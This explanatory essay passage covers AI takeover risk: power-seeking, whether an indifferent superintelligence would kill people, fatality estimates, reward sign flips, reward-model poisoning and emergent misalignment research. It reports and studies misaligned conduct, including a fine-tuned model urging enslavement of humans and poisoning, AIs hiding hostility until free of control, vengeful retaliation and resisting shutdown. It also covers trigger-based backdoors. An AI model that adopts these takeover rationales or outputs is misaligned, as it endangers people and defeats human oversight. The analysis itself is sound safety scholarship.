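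Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, would let an agent get whatever it wants, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Most expected utility maximizers would therefore be tempted by a good chance of it, unless they already had excellent prospects or would have to sacrifice a great deal to pursue it. In a world like today's, where even the most powerful people have nothing close to absolute power and pursuing it can mean giving up a quiet life, he thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little. He leaves open how likely a random agent is to seek power when its chances are limited and failure would leave it much worse off, which is the case that matters most for AIs whose takeover attempts might fail.

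He also notes that one agent's power needn't come at another's expense. If some friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with any topping another suggested, every one of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents have reason to fight over power when they want different things and won't give way.

On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would want to share the universe with as few others as possible, ideally none. They expect it to care about many strange things, and having the whole universe would give it more resources for any preference it can never fully satisfy. Like the planets in the earlier example, a single preference of this kind could outweigh many modest ones. But this depends on how the AI weighs its preferences. If it valued a tenth of the universe almost as much as the whole, it would have little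 reason to fight for the rest.

### Are states a fair comparison?

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that future AIs will have long-term goals and favour some people over others, and so will come into conflict with humans. They add that instrumental convergence would lead these AIs to seek power. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, replies that states also have long-term goals, favour their own citizens and fight wars, but that this alone is hardly a strong reason to expect them to destroy humanity. That prediction would need a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons in the hands of reckless leaders.

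Svarc argues that wanting some power doesn't imply always seeking more, just as a father who needs some resources to look after his children needn't always try to get more. To predict destruction, Cappelen and colleagues would have to show that, for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power at humanity's expense is an AI's best chance of achieving everything it wants. Svarc thinks this is much less plausible than Bostrom's thesis, since a capable AI may have many goals, perhaps including deferring to people or avoiding violence.

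Cappelen and colleagues sympathize with both points but give two replies. First, states keep the peace partly through deterrence, which requires roughly comparable power, and people may be unable to deter something vastly stronger than they are. Second, their argument covers thousands of years, and they think states could well cause an extinction-level catastrophe in that time too.

But deterrence can't fully explain peace between states. France could easily conquer Monaco, but it would gain little, other countries would object, and most French people would think it wrong. A superintelligence with no equals wouldn't have to worry about objections, so people's safety would depend on how much it stood to gain from a takeover and whether it cared about them. Companies are a poor guide to how a superintelligence would behave for a similar reason. Carlsmith notes that they can do things no individual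 can, but human abilities still limit them and human values still guide them.

Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that people could make the danger worse by treating AIs badly. If people constantly destroyed and replaced AIs, took the products of their labour and frustrated their goals, an AI's desire for survival or power would be more likely to end in catastrophe. In the inequality, the value of peace to such AIs would be very low. They propose estimating how likely an AI is to seek power, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely catastrophe would be if both happened. With made-up values of 50%, 20% and 30%, the product is 3%. They say this argument needs to contribute only a few percentage points, because it is one of several reasons to doubt that alignment will succeed.

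A world with many superintelligent AIs would be more like the world of states, a possibility that Dung raised in his response to their paper. Suppose each AI has an even chance of being aligned with human values. If there is only one, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving. If there are many and they bargain, the aligned half might secure about half of all resources, and humanity would survive with that share. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a very simple model and point out that it could fail if the AIs fought instead of bargaining, if the aligned ones were less capable, or if the others could easily destroy humanity even with aligned AIs around.

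## Would an indifferent superintelligence kill everyone?

An AI that had taken over and was completely indifferent to people would have no wish to hurt them, but it might still kill them. Yudkowsky (2006) made the best-known argument for this in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. The AI doesn't hate you or love you, he wrote, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He drafted the essay in August 2006 for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008).

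In a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky put the idea in economic terms. To a paperclip maximizer, he argued, every living person is an opportunity cost, because it could make paperclips out of them instead. Caplan agreed, but doubted that any AI would become so much more capable than people so quickly.

An adult's body contains about four grams of iron, enough for a few paperclips. The atoms in people's bodies, which Yudkowsky's sentence refers to, therefore matter less than the other things people need to stay alive. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

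### Energy, habitat and rivals

Soares gives the full argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*, starting with energy. Living things contain a lot of it, and an AI that burned them could think faster or launch its space probes sooner. Probes launched sooner could reach more galaxies, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant ones out of reach. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area.

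If he's right, burning every living thing would yield about as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in ten days. Only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light reaches us, so the Sun gives off that much energy in less than a thousandth of a second. Soares argues that the AI need not ignore the biosphere in favor of the Sun, because it can use both. An indifferent AI's decision to use the biosphere would depend only on whether it contains more energy than it takes to collect. Using the Sun would be just as deadly, since the Earth would freeze if the AI took the Sun apart or enclosed it in solar collectors (a *Dyson sphere*).

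Industry could kill people long before that. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who replied to Soares in the comments, finds it much more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrialization would wreck the climate. An AI's factories could keep running in conditions that no person would survive. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) mentions boiling oceans as one possible result.

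People might also be a threat to the AI. If they built one superintelligence, they could build another that might be able to fight the first. Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to take people apart than to protect everything from whatever they built next, or to monitor them while they tried to evade the monitoring. Another commenter replies that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, and that this would take few resources compared with keeping the person fed.

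As an AI gets stronger, it can guard against people more easily, so it has less reason to kill them for fear that they might build a rival. But its industry, which can't boil an ocean while the AI is weak, would do far more damage once the AI is very strong.

### Horses, cows and ants

Cows have survived alongside much more powerful people, Soares argues, because we don't yet know how to turn a cow's parts into something more useful to us than a cow. If laboratories learn to grow good meat, the number of cows may collapse, as the number of horses did after the car was invented. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like them. An AI would likewise keep people alive if it enjoyed having them around more than it enjoyed whatever it could make from them, but Soares says nobody knows how to build such an AI.

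Yudkowsky and Soares return to the example of horses in chapter 5 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and add chickens. According to a student's summary, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (Chapters 5 & 6)* (Dineen, 2026), people bred fewer horses once they had better transport, but they still breed chickens because they have no better way of making what chickens provide. Chickens have survived by being useful, and most live badly. The book also rejects the hope that an AI would keep people as pets.

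The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber prefers to compare people with ants. A reader of Caplan's blog quotes him as saying that very smart AIs will be interested mostly in each other, just as people are interested mostly in people. We are much smarter than ants, but we kill only the few that invade our homes. Another reader objects that ants do useful ecological work, and that people might be the only thing on Earth that could threaten the AI.

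Ants also survive because humans build on only part of the land, even though builders don't look for nests first. If an AI's projects were as limited as ours, its indifference might be harmless to most people, but Soares describes an AI that can use the whole Sun.

### Trading with a stronger party

Unlike ants, people could offer to work. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, a result economists call *comparative advantage*. Suppose an AI and a village both need solar panels and shirts.

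| | Panels it could make in a day | Shirts it could make in a day instead |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Village | 1 | 4 |

The village spends the day making four shirts and sells them to the AI for two panels. The village would have needed two days to make two panels itself. The AI would have had to give up four panels to make four shirts, so it is two panels better off.

This result compares trading with leaving each other alone, but doesn't consider theft. Suppose the AI could make another 50 panels a day by covering the village's fields with factories, and would lose only the day's trade if it tried to seize them and failed. Trading saves it two panels, so it would try to seize the fields if its chance of success were above 2/50, or 4%. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* describes an AI so productive that, if the universe were going to last only one more day, it would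 try to take a person's resources with a one in fifty thousand chance of success. Comparative advantage leads to trade when something already protects people from seizure, but it doesn't provide that protection.

Soares adds that a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that doesn't ask for payment. According to Dineen, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the related point that machines can produce more than people while using very little power. The book's *Resources for Chapter 5* claims more generally that humans "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem".

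### The price of sparing humanity

Christiano thinks complete indifference is possible but unlikely. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guesses that killing humanity would give an AI only a billionth to a trillionth more resources. Most of the gain would come from saving time. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year. If the AI could use the galaxies it reached for ten billion years, a month would be about one part in 120 billion of that time.

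Christiano argues that sparing humanity would take so small a share of an AI's resources that even a tiny preference for or against it would decide whether the AI did so. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People would gladly spend more than that on protecting the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano finds it plausible that the chance of an AI caring a little is as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

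Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* starts from a similar number and draws the opposite conclusion. An AI that left a gap in a Dyson sphere for the Earth's sunlight would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. That is the same share as $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, and Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it.

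Bernard Arnault probably wouldn't give you $77, but he probably wouldn't have you killed for it either. Most people see a large difference between refusing a gift and taking a life, and an AI that cared even a little about people might see it too. A completely indifferent AI wouldn't, because it would lose the same amount of sunlight whether it was giving us a gift or sparing our lives. Yudkowsky's comparison therefore fits the AI he has in mind, but it doesn't show that a real AI would be completely indifferent.

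Saving people would also take fewer resources than saving their planet. Greenblatt thinks preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. Keeping people in shelters while industry destroyed the environment outside would take less. Scanning their brains and running them as software would take even less, perhaps a trillionth. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he suggests that an AI could build at full speed until it was able to make the shelters, then pause while it moved everyone in. He expects the pause to last less than a year and probably less than a month.

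Christiano nevertheless thought that a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, rather than 99%. His main worry was haste during a conflict. If several powerful AIs were fighting, a lead of a few days could give one of them a much larger share of everything, so an AI that stopped to move people to safety could lose out. He also thought that a weak AI might kill many people to win, perhaps by carrying out threats, or that an AI might have a goal incompatible with human survival, such as turning the Earth itself into a data centre. He considered each of these more likely than death from pure indifference.

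Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead quickly. He also says his post is only about AIs that don't care at all. The two mostly agree on that narrower question but disagree about how likely such an AI is.

### Caring a little about the wrong thing

Soares thinks that making a superintelligence care even a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, because he thinks the hard part is getting an AI to care about the right thing, even slightly. The AI that wanted smiles, for example, cared about the wrong thing.

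Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans, but he worries that it would make improvements. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of parasites that eat animals alive, if they could. An AI might likewise replace humanity with a version it liked better, which Soares counts as killing us.

The book's website, If Anyone Builds It, gives further examples as illustrations, not predictions. Suppose an AI cares slightly about "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might enforce the moral views of the 2020s for ever. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, because there are so many of them.

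Greenblatt replies by asking whether people who discovered aliens that wanted to go on living on their planet would do anything to them that the aliens considered as bad as death. He implies that they would not, and finds it plausible that an AI would learn the same respect for others' wishes. Such an AI would ask people before improving them, unlike the conservationists in Soares's example, who don't ask the parasites.

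Another commenter imagines a harder case, in which all the conscious beings on a planet want to build a paperclip maximizer and let it turn them and their children into paperclips. Many people would want to stop them by force. So even kind people respect a stranger's wishes only up to a point, and nobody knows where that point would be for an AI.

It is also hard to say what "a little" means. One of Greenblatt's readers imagines an AI that counts each death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. With eight billion people alive, it would give up as many as eight million stars to save them, so the reader concludes that it would slow its expansion to keep everyone alive. But a commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that a billionth of everything an AI could reach might be a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. The AI in the example would let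 everyone die rather than give up that many.

Greenblatt replies that by slight caring he means a willingness to spend a billionth of one's resources, however large they are, and that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter thinks this is a human habit that a superintelligence is unlikely to share. If an AI's concern for people is worth a fixed amount, a large enough universe will outweigh it, as 10,000 planets did in the previous section, but the size of the universe doesn't matter if that concern grows with the AI's wealth.

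Christiano hopes that AIs will have messy preferences that include a little kindness. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, addresses this hope with a parable. One engineer says that an AI won't be obsessed with a single thing. Another replies that people would look obsessed to a creature that wanted only titanium cubes, since we would fill galaxies with happy civilizations and never set one galaxy aside for cubes.

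That is fair, but people might well spare a shelf for cubes, and the Earth is a far smaller share of an AI's universe than a shelf is of a house. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that people care a little about all sorts of things, and predicts that some reader will bring forty-one stones into the house just to prove a point about human values. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that caring about so many things is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure, and don't expect AIs to have it.

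### How many people would die?

Some writers have offered personal estimates of these risks, which no experiment or historical record could confirm. Greenblatt, who calls his own notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people then alive would die on average, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. He counts it as death if an AI alters people against their will in ways they would consider as bad as dying, so he and Soares agree about many of the altered copies.

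He first considers industry, giving an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive and a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. The AIs might, for example, be in an industrial race, never act on such a minor priority, or be too impatient to accept the delay. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%. A 30% chance of a much stronger motive raises the odds of survival slightly, as does the chance that the AIs wouldn't want rapid growth.

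| Cause of death | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance that it causes extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill people or drastically alter them | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | Not given, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for the takeover itself are conditional on industry not causing extinction. Combining all the figures, Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance that everyone dies. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to about half.

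He thinks an AI could often take over without mass killing, because human coups are surprisingly bloodless and early massacres would provoke a stronger response. Commenters on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* object that coup leaders want a population to rule, or at least trading partners who won't impose sanctions, while an AI with its own robots would need neither.

Much of the 85% depends on the AI trading with someone other than us. Greenblatt thinks aliens whom the AI later meets might reward it for having kept people alive. He includes *acausal trade*, in which parties who can't communicate each do something for the other because they predict that the other will do the same. In the comments, he later put the chance that AIs would themselves care enough to keep people alive at about 35%. He put the chance that trade would give them enough incentive at about 75%, provided they care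 about such deals and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

If these two chances were independent, at least one motive would exist about 84% of the time, close to Greenblatt's original figure, though he acknowledges that they are correlated. Without trade, only the 35% chance would remain, and the chance that a motive exists and is enough would fall from about 70% to 28%. Anyone who finds trade with aliens far-fetched should therefore expect many more deaths than he does. One commenter doubts that the trading partners would want what people want, since some might prefer humanity frozen or in a zoo. Another reader puts the chance that AIs would have even a small motive, from any source, at no more than 10–15%. Greenblatt became slightly less optimistic and raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people to about 35%.

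The research leadership of MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky works, puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. This figure includes the chance that someone builds a superintelligence and loses control of it, whereas Greenblatt assumes that a takeover has already happened, so the two aren't directly comparable. MIRI's figure is still far more pessimistic, because Greenblatt's estimates imply about a 25% chance of extinction even if a takeover were certain.

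An average death toll of 50% could mean that half of humanity dies, or that there is an even chance of everyone dying and of nobody dying. There is a good case for expecting something closer to the second. People would fight an AI that was heating up the oceans, and they would either stop it early or give it a new reason to kill them all. Deaths could also rise suddenly once hospitals, power grids and armies collapsed, because most people depend on them in a disaster. But this reasoning applies best to a single AI strong enough to carry out its plans. A weaker one, with only what Sotala calls a major strategic advantage, could kill millions of people and still lose.

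## Where could active hostility come from?

Greenblatt thought that AIs wanting to kill or drastically alter people were about a third as likely as industrial expansion to kill a large share of humanity. Many researchers have long treated malice as the less likely danger, mainly because few possible final goals are aimed at harming people. Suppose an AI's final goal could concern any one of a thousand things, from paperclips to human welfare, and the AI could want either more or less of that thing. If all 2,000 goals were equally likely, only one AI in 2,000 would want people to fare badly. The same argument makes kindness just as unlikely, since only one in 2,000 would want people to fare well.

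But developers try to give an AI the goal of human welfare rather than choosing its goal at random. If they fail, the AI may still end up with a goal about people. Thorstad's objection to the power-seeking theorems applies here too, because the relevant goals are those an AI could easily have ended up with.

The economist Robin Hanson wrote about people's tendency to look for villains in his December 2008 post "The Bad Guy Bias". The post was part of a debate about AI with Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). According to MinibearRex's summary, *Seq Rerun The Bad Guy Bias*, people see a tragedy as worse if an agent caused it, so they may worry too little about disasters that nobody planned.

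Experiments support the first half of that claim. In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, people judged intended harms to be worse than identical unintended ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* describes a test in which participants estimated the total damage from a town's water shortage as the separate amounts flashed on a screen. Those who blamed a drought came within about $100, while those who read that a man had diverted the water on purpose guessed about $2,200 too high, even when they could earn money by being accurate.

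This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that someone must intend a catastrophe for it to happen. But it isn't evidence about AI, because people can exaggerate a real danger.

### Who would want everyone dead?

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all humans into five categories, based on whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. It illustrates each category with a story.

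| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | What the killers want |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Solar panels for machines replace farmland, and people starve | No one is trying to kill |
| States | Automated drone fleets answer each border violation with a bigger one | To defend territory |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine | To survive and bargain |
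| Individuals | A small group rehearses an attack in a simulated world until it works | The end of humanity |
| AI | AIs that run companies take over, then harvest people as fuel and building material | To keep their economy growing |

Only the group of individuals wants humanity dead for its own sake. The AIs in the last row intend to kill, but they don't hate anyone. Critch and Tsimerman also count a disaster as intentional if someone set out to kill a few people and nearly everyone died. Intent to kill is therefore a much broader category than hostility.

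People who want to kill out of hatred are the simplest source of a hostile AI, because they could build one on purpose. Few possible goals are hostile, so an AI is unlikely to acquire one by chance, but that offers no protection against someone who deliberately gives it one. They might instead order an obedient AI to do the killing. The result would be the same for the victims, but an obedient AI would stop if its owners changed their minds, while an AI that shared their hatred would continue.

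In the Science Media Centre's *“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI*, Paul Röttger of the University of Oxford points out that bad actors can already train misbehaviour into models. He adds that retraining a strong model is expensive, and that companies that sell retraining filter out malicious uses. Those filters don't protect models that people can download and train on their own computers.

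### A reversed sign

In 2019, OpenAI researchers accidentally trained a model to do the opposite of what they wanted. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how they were using human ratings to teach a language model to continue passages of text in a positive tone. In simplified form, training raised this score:

score = r − β × KL

Here r is the predicted human rating, KL measures how far the model's writing has drifted from the ordinary language the original model produced, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized.

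During an overnight training run, a bug flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually produce gibberish, because reversing the whole score also rewards drift. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the drift penalty, and the two reversals seem to have cancelled out for that term, leaving −r − β × KL. The model still had to write fluently, but it was now rewarded for text that people would rate poorly. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

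Most bugs make a system useless, but this one produced what the paper calls "maximally bad output" because the system had already learned what people disliked. The better an AI understands human welfare, the more harm it could do if it pursued the opposite.

Anyone who had looked at the output would have stopped the training, and the paper suggests letting any rater halt it. A reversal would be more dangerous if it happened after testing, or if the AI understood its situation well enough to behave as intended until it was free of human control.

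Bad data can cause a reversal too. Developers often train a separate network, a *reward model*, to predict human ratings. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that 1,000 examples preferring harmful answers in one subject reversed a leading reward model's preferences in seven others. Any language model then trained on its scores would be trained toward those reversed preferences. The result shows that a small amount of bad data can be enough, but the researchers chose the harmful examples deliberately, so it doesn't show how often such data gets into training by accident.

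### When spite pays

An agent in a conflict can benefit from being vengeful. Suppose a company is thinking of seizing an AI's computers, which are worth 10 to whoever holds them. The AI could retaliate, but it would lose a further 2 and the company would lose 15. If the AI cares only about its own resources, it won't retaliate, because it would lose 2 and recover nothing. The company knows this and takes the computers. If the AI is known to be vengeful, the company expects to end up with 10 − 15 = −5, so it leaves the AI alone.

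The vengeful AI does better even if deterrence sometimes fails. If one company in 20 attacks anyway, the vengeful AI averages 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−2) = 9.4, while the forgiving AI gets nothing. But when deterrence fails, the vengeful AI causes damage that helps nobody.

Competition can also favour spite without any threats. Suppose two trading programs each earn £100, and one can spend £1 to cost its rival £3. Sabotage wastes £1 if developers judge each program by its own earnings, but if they keep only the higher earner, the saboteur wins by £99 to £97. Repeating this selection many times would produce programs that pay to hurt rivals. The effect should be weaker among many competitors, because hurting one rival out of a hundred barely improves a program's rank.

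These examples concern incentives and don't show that any real AI has become spiteful. An AI that learned spite against other programs might not direct it at people. People could still suffer if an AI were bargaining with a government, or with a second AI that wanted to protect humanity. The AI might threaten people because the other side cared about them, which would make that threat the most likely to work.

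### Concern that turns into harm

Two of the motives that Critch and Tsimerman attribute to murderous individuals are forms of concern for others. Some want justice for genocide, oppression or damage to the environment. Others think that people are suffering and want to end that suffering by ending human life.

An AI could become hostile if it learned part of human morality and gave that part too much weight. Many people think that someone who has done something terrible deserves to suffer. An AI that learned this desire for punishment without mercy or a sense of proportion would want some people to come to harm as an end in itself. An AI that killed people out of pity would not be hostile in this sense.

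### A villain learned from text

Language models learn from writing that contains many hostile characters, even if hostile goals are rare among all possible goals. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit research group, found that training a model on insecure code makes it hostile, as mentioned in the first section.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the experiment. The researchers collected 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o on these examples, meaning they gave the finished model further training on a small, specialized set of data. When they asked the new model for ratings out of 100, it gave its code 15 for security and itself 40 for alignment. It refused to give them a recipe for napalm.

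The model's answers to harmless questions were worse. Asked for philosophical thoughts, it said that AIs should enslave humans. It advised a woman who had had enough of her husband to bake him muffins containing antifreeze. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, it suggested a large dose of sleeping pills to someone who was bored, and often named Hitler or Stalin as an inspiring historical figure. Its favourite fictional AIs included Skynet, the machine that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

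Some of these answers suggest an instrumental motive. In one, the model wrote that it wished it could kill humans who were dangerous to it, because that would keep it safe. But poisoning a bored stranger wouldn't help it achieve anything.

The model gave hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley and colleagues called the effect *emergent misalignment* and varied the training to find its cause.

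| Training | Hostile answers to harmless questions |
|---|---|
| The same requests, answered with secure code | None |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it for educational purposes | None |
| Training to stop the model refusing harmful requests | Much rarer |
| Insecure code only when the request contains a trigger | Only when the trigger is present |
| 500 different examples instead of 6,000 | Few |
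| Numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, instead of code | Yes |

The second row is the most informative, because the code was identical and only the request had changed. A simplified calculation shows why the request could matter. Suppose a model starts with a one in a thousand chance that the character giving its answers is malicious. A helpful programmer hides a flaw in 1% of answers, and a malicious one in 50%. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so after three the chance is over 99%. But if a student asks for a flawed example, either programmer would supply it, so the odds don't change.

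Real training needs far more than three examples. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a careless programmer wrote the flawed code without meaning any harm. That possibility may be one reason most of the model's answers stayed harmless.

### Inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the malicious character inside GPT-4o. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's internal activity into many *features*, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice, then strengthened or weakened the ones that had changed most.

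The feature with the strongest effect responded mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several other important features responded to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues also rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, and it sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in its reasoning. A reward is only a number, with no villainous text to copy, so the model probably already had this persona available.

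Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four smaller models. In one of them, strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. They then searched a million web pages for text that activated these features and found many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these pages didn't reliably make the models hostile, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another AI wrote from the same material made them hostile in up to about 10% of cases. They suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role rather than create a new one.

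Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think talk of an evil persona is misleading. They compared the original model's internal activity on each test question with its activity on the training examples. The less similar the activity was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. Models instructed to act evil showed no such consistent pattern. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content also cut the effect by about half.

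These results rule out a complete change of character that shows in every conversation. They are compatible with a character that some questions bring out more than others, which Wang and colleagues' features would also lead us to expect. Different training data may bring out different characters too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour and found that models with similar overall rates of bad behaviour could behave very differently.

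The rates are uncertain. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had AI judges score the same answers under different settings, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but odd data, such as unpopular tastes in art and music, and about 6% of its coherent answers were misaligned. So some of what looks like learned malice may be a side effect of training on any odd data. That can't explain the whole effect in GPT-4o, because training on the same insecure code didn't cause misalignment when the user in the training examples had asked for it.

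### Can training remove it?

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model on secure code after training on insecure code had made it hostile. About 120 examples reduced its rate of malicious answers to 0.1%. Using a similar amount of correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code. They caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

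In *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on risky financial advice seemed to recover after 40 good examples, and then to resist a second round of bad ones. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of this rapid recovery disappeared. They could also make the recovered model misaligned again, so retraining can suppress hostile answers without making a model immune to further bad training.

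### Is a hostile persona a hostile goal?

Betley and colleagues' model does badly on Armstrong's test for a goal because it didn't pursue harm consistently. It usually gave harmless answers, and it refused to explain how to make napalm, although an agent that wanted people dead would have explained it willingly. Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, told Quanta Magazine that such models are "not coherent". The model also expressed its hostility openly when asked, while an AI planning a treacherous turn would hide it.

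Gupta and colleagues point out that the same behaviour can come from role-play, a misunderstood instruction or a real internal goal. The evidence for a goal would be stronger if a model kept trying to harm people in unfamiliar situations, when doing so hindered its other aims and nothing in the conversation suggested that it play a villain.

But an AI can do harm without having a stable goal. If it plays a hostile character, it can do real harm for as long as it stays in character. For an AI that acts on its own, the important question is how long that lasts. Suppose a plan takes five harmful steps, and the AI has a 20% chance of choosing each one. If the choices are independent, it completes the plan in about 0.03% of attempts. If each harmful step makes the next one 90% likely, because the AI tends to stay in character, it completes the plan in about 13% of attempts. Testing the AI on separate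 questions with short answers can't distinguish between these cases.

Röttger thinks that, for now, the effect will rarely arise by accident, because fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data almost never causes it. He also notes that the effect doesn't give a model new dangerous abilities.

### Worse than extinction

Critch and Tsimerman consider only killing, but a hostile AI could do worse. An AI that wanted people to suffer would have a reason to keep them alive, and perhaps to create more of them. If it controlled the resources of many planets, it could cause far more suffering than there has ever been on Earth. An AI making threats might also prefer to threaten people with fates worse than death, because they would give up more to avoid them.

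An AI that nearly shared human values could produce such an outcome without any hostility.

| What the AI wants | What happens to people |
|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | They die out |
| As many living people as possible | Vast numbers live in whatever conditions are cheapest |
| As many happy people as possible, with a reversed sign on happiness | Vast numbers live in misery |
| What people actually value | They flourish |

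The AIs in the second and third rows have goals much closer to human values than the paperclip maximizer's, but they could create worlds much worse than an empty one. This is because an AI that cares whether people exist has a reason to fill the universe with them.

How much this matters depends on the odds. Suppose a good future is worth 100, extinction 0 and a terrible near miss −500. Trying to give an AI human values is then better than extinction only if success is more than five times as likely as a terrible near miss. Most mistakes might lead to extinction or a merely disappointing future, in which case the attempt would still be well worth making, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate these probabilities.

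Developers could reduce the risk by giving an AI a narrow task and only the information about people that the task requires. If the shopping program had only price data, reversing its goal would lead to an enormous bill. If it also had information about the daughter's allergy, a reversed goal could kill her. But without that information, it might buy her peanuts by mistake even with the right goal.

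## What do stories about AI get wrong, and do they shape AI itself?

Novelists and film-makers have imagined machines with nearly every motive discussed so far, including hatred. People often first meet the idea of dangerous AI in fiction. Yudkowsky writes in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that when he tries to introduce the subject, more than half the time the first thing he hears is a comparison with the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

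| The machine's motive | Work | What the story gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Revolt | *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's 1920 play, which introduced the word "robot" | Customers want cheap labour so much that the factory keeps selling robots after the danger is clear |
| Revolt | *The Terminator* (1984) and its 1991 sequel | The military computer Skynet attacks when its operators try to switch it off, and almost any goal would give it a reason to resist |
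| Hatred | "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (Harlan Ellison, 1967) | The computer AM keeps its last five victims alive to torture them, so a hostile AI can be worse than one that only kills |
| Conflicting orders | *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | HAL 9000 has to inform its crew accurately and also hide the mission's purpose from them, and it kills without malice |
| Smothering care | "With Folded Hands" (Jack Williamson, 1947) | Robots that guard people from harm forbid anything risky and operate on the brains of those who stay unhappy |
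| Rule for humanity's own good | *Colossus* (D. F. Jones, 1966) | A defence computer takes over without wanting everyone dead, and its Soviet rival joins it instead of restraining it |
| Indifference | *Universal Paperclips* (Frank Lantz, 2017) | The player is the AI, and uses up the universe without disliking anyone |

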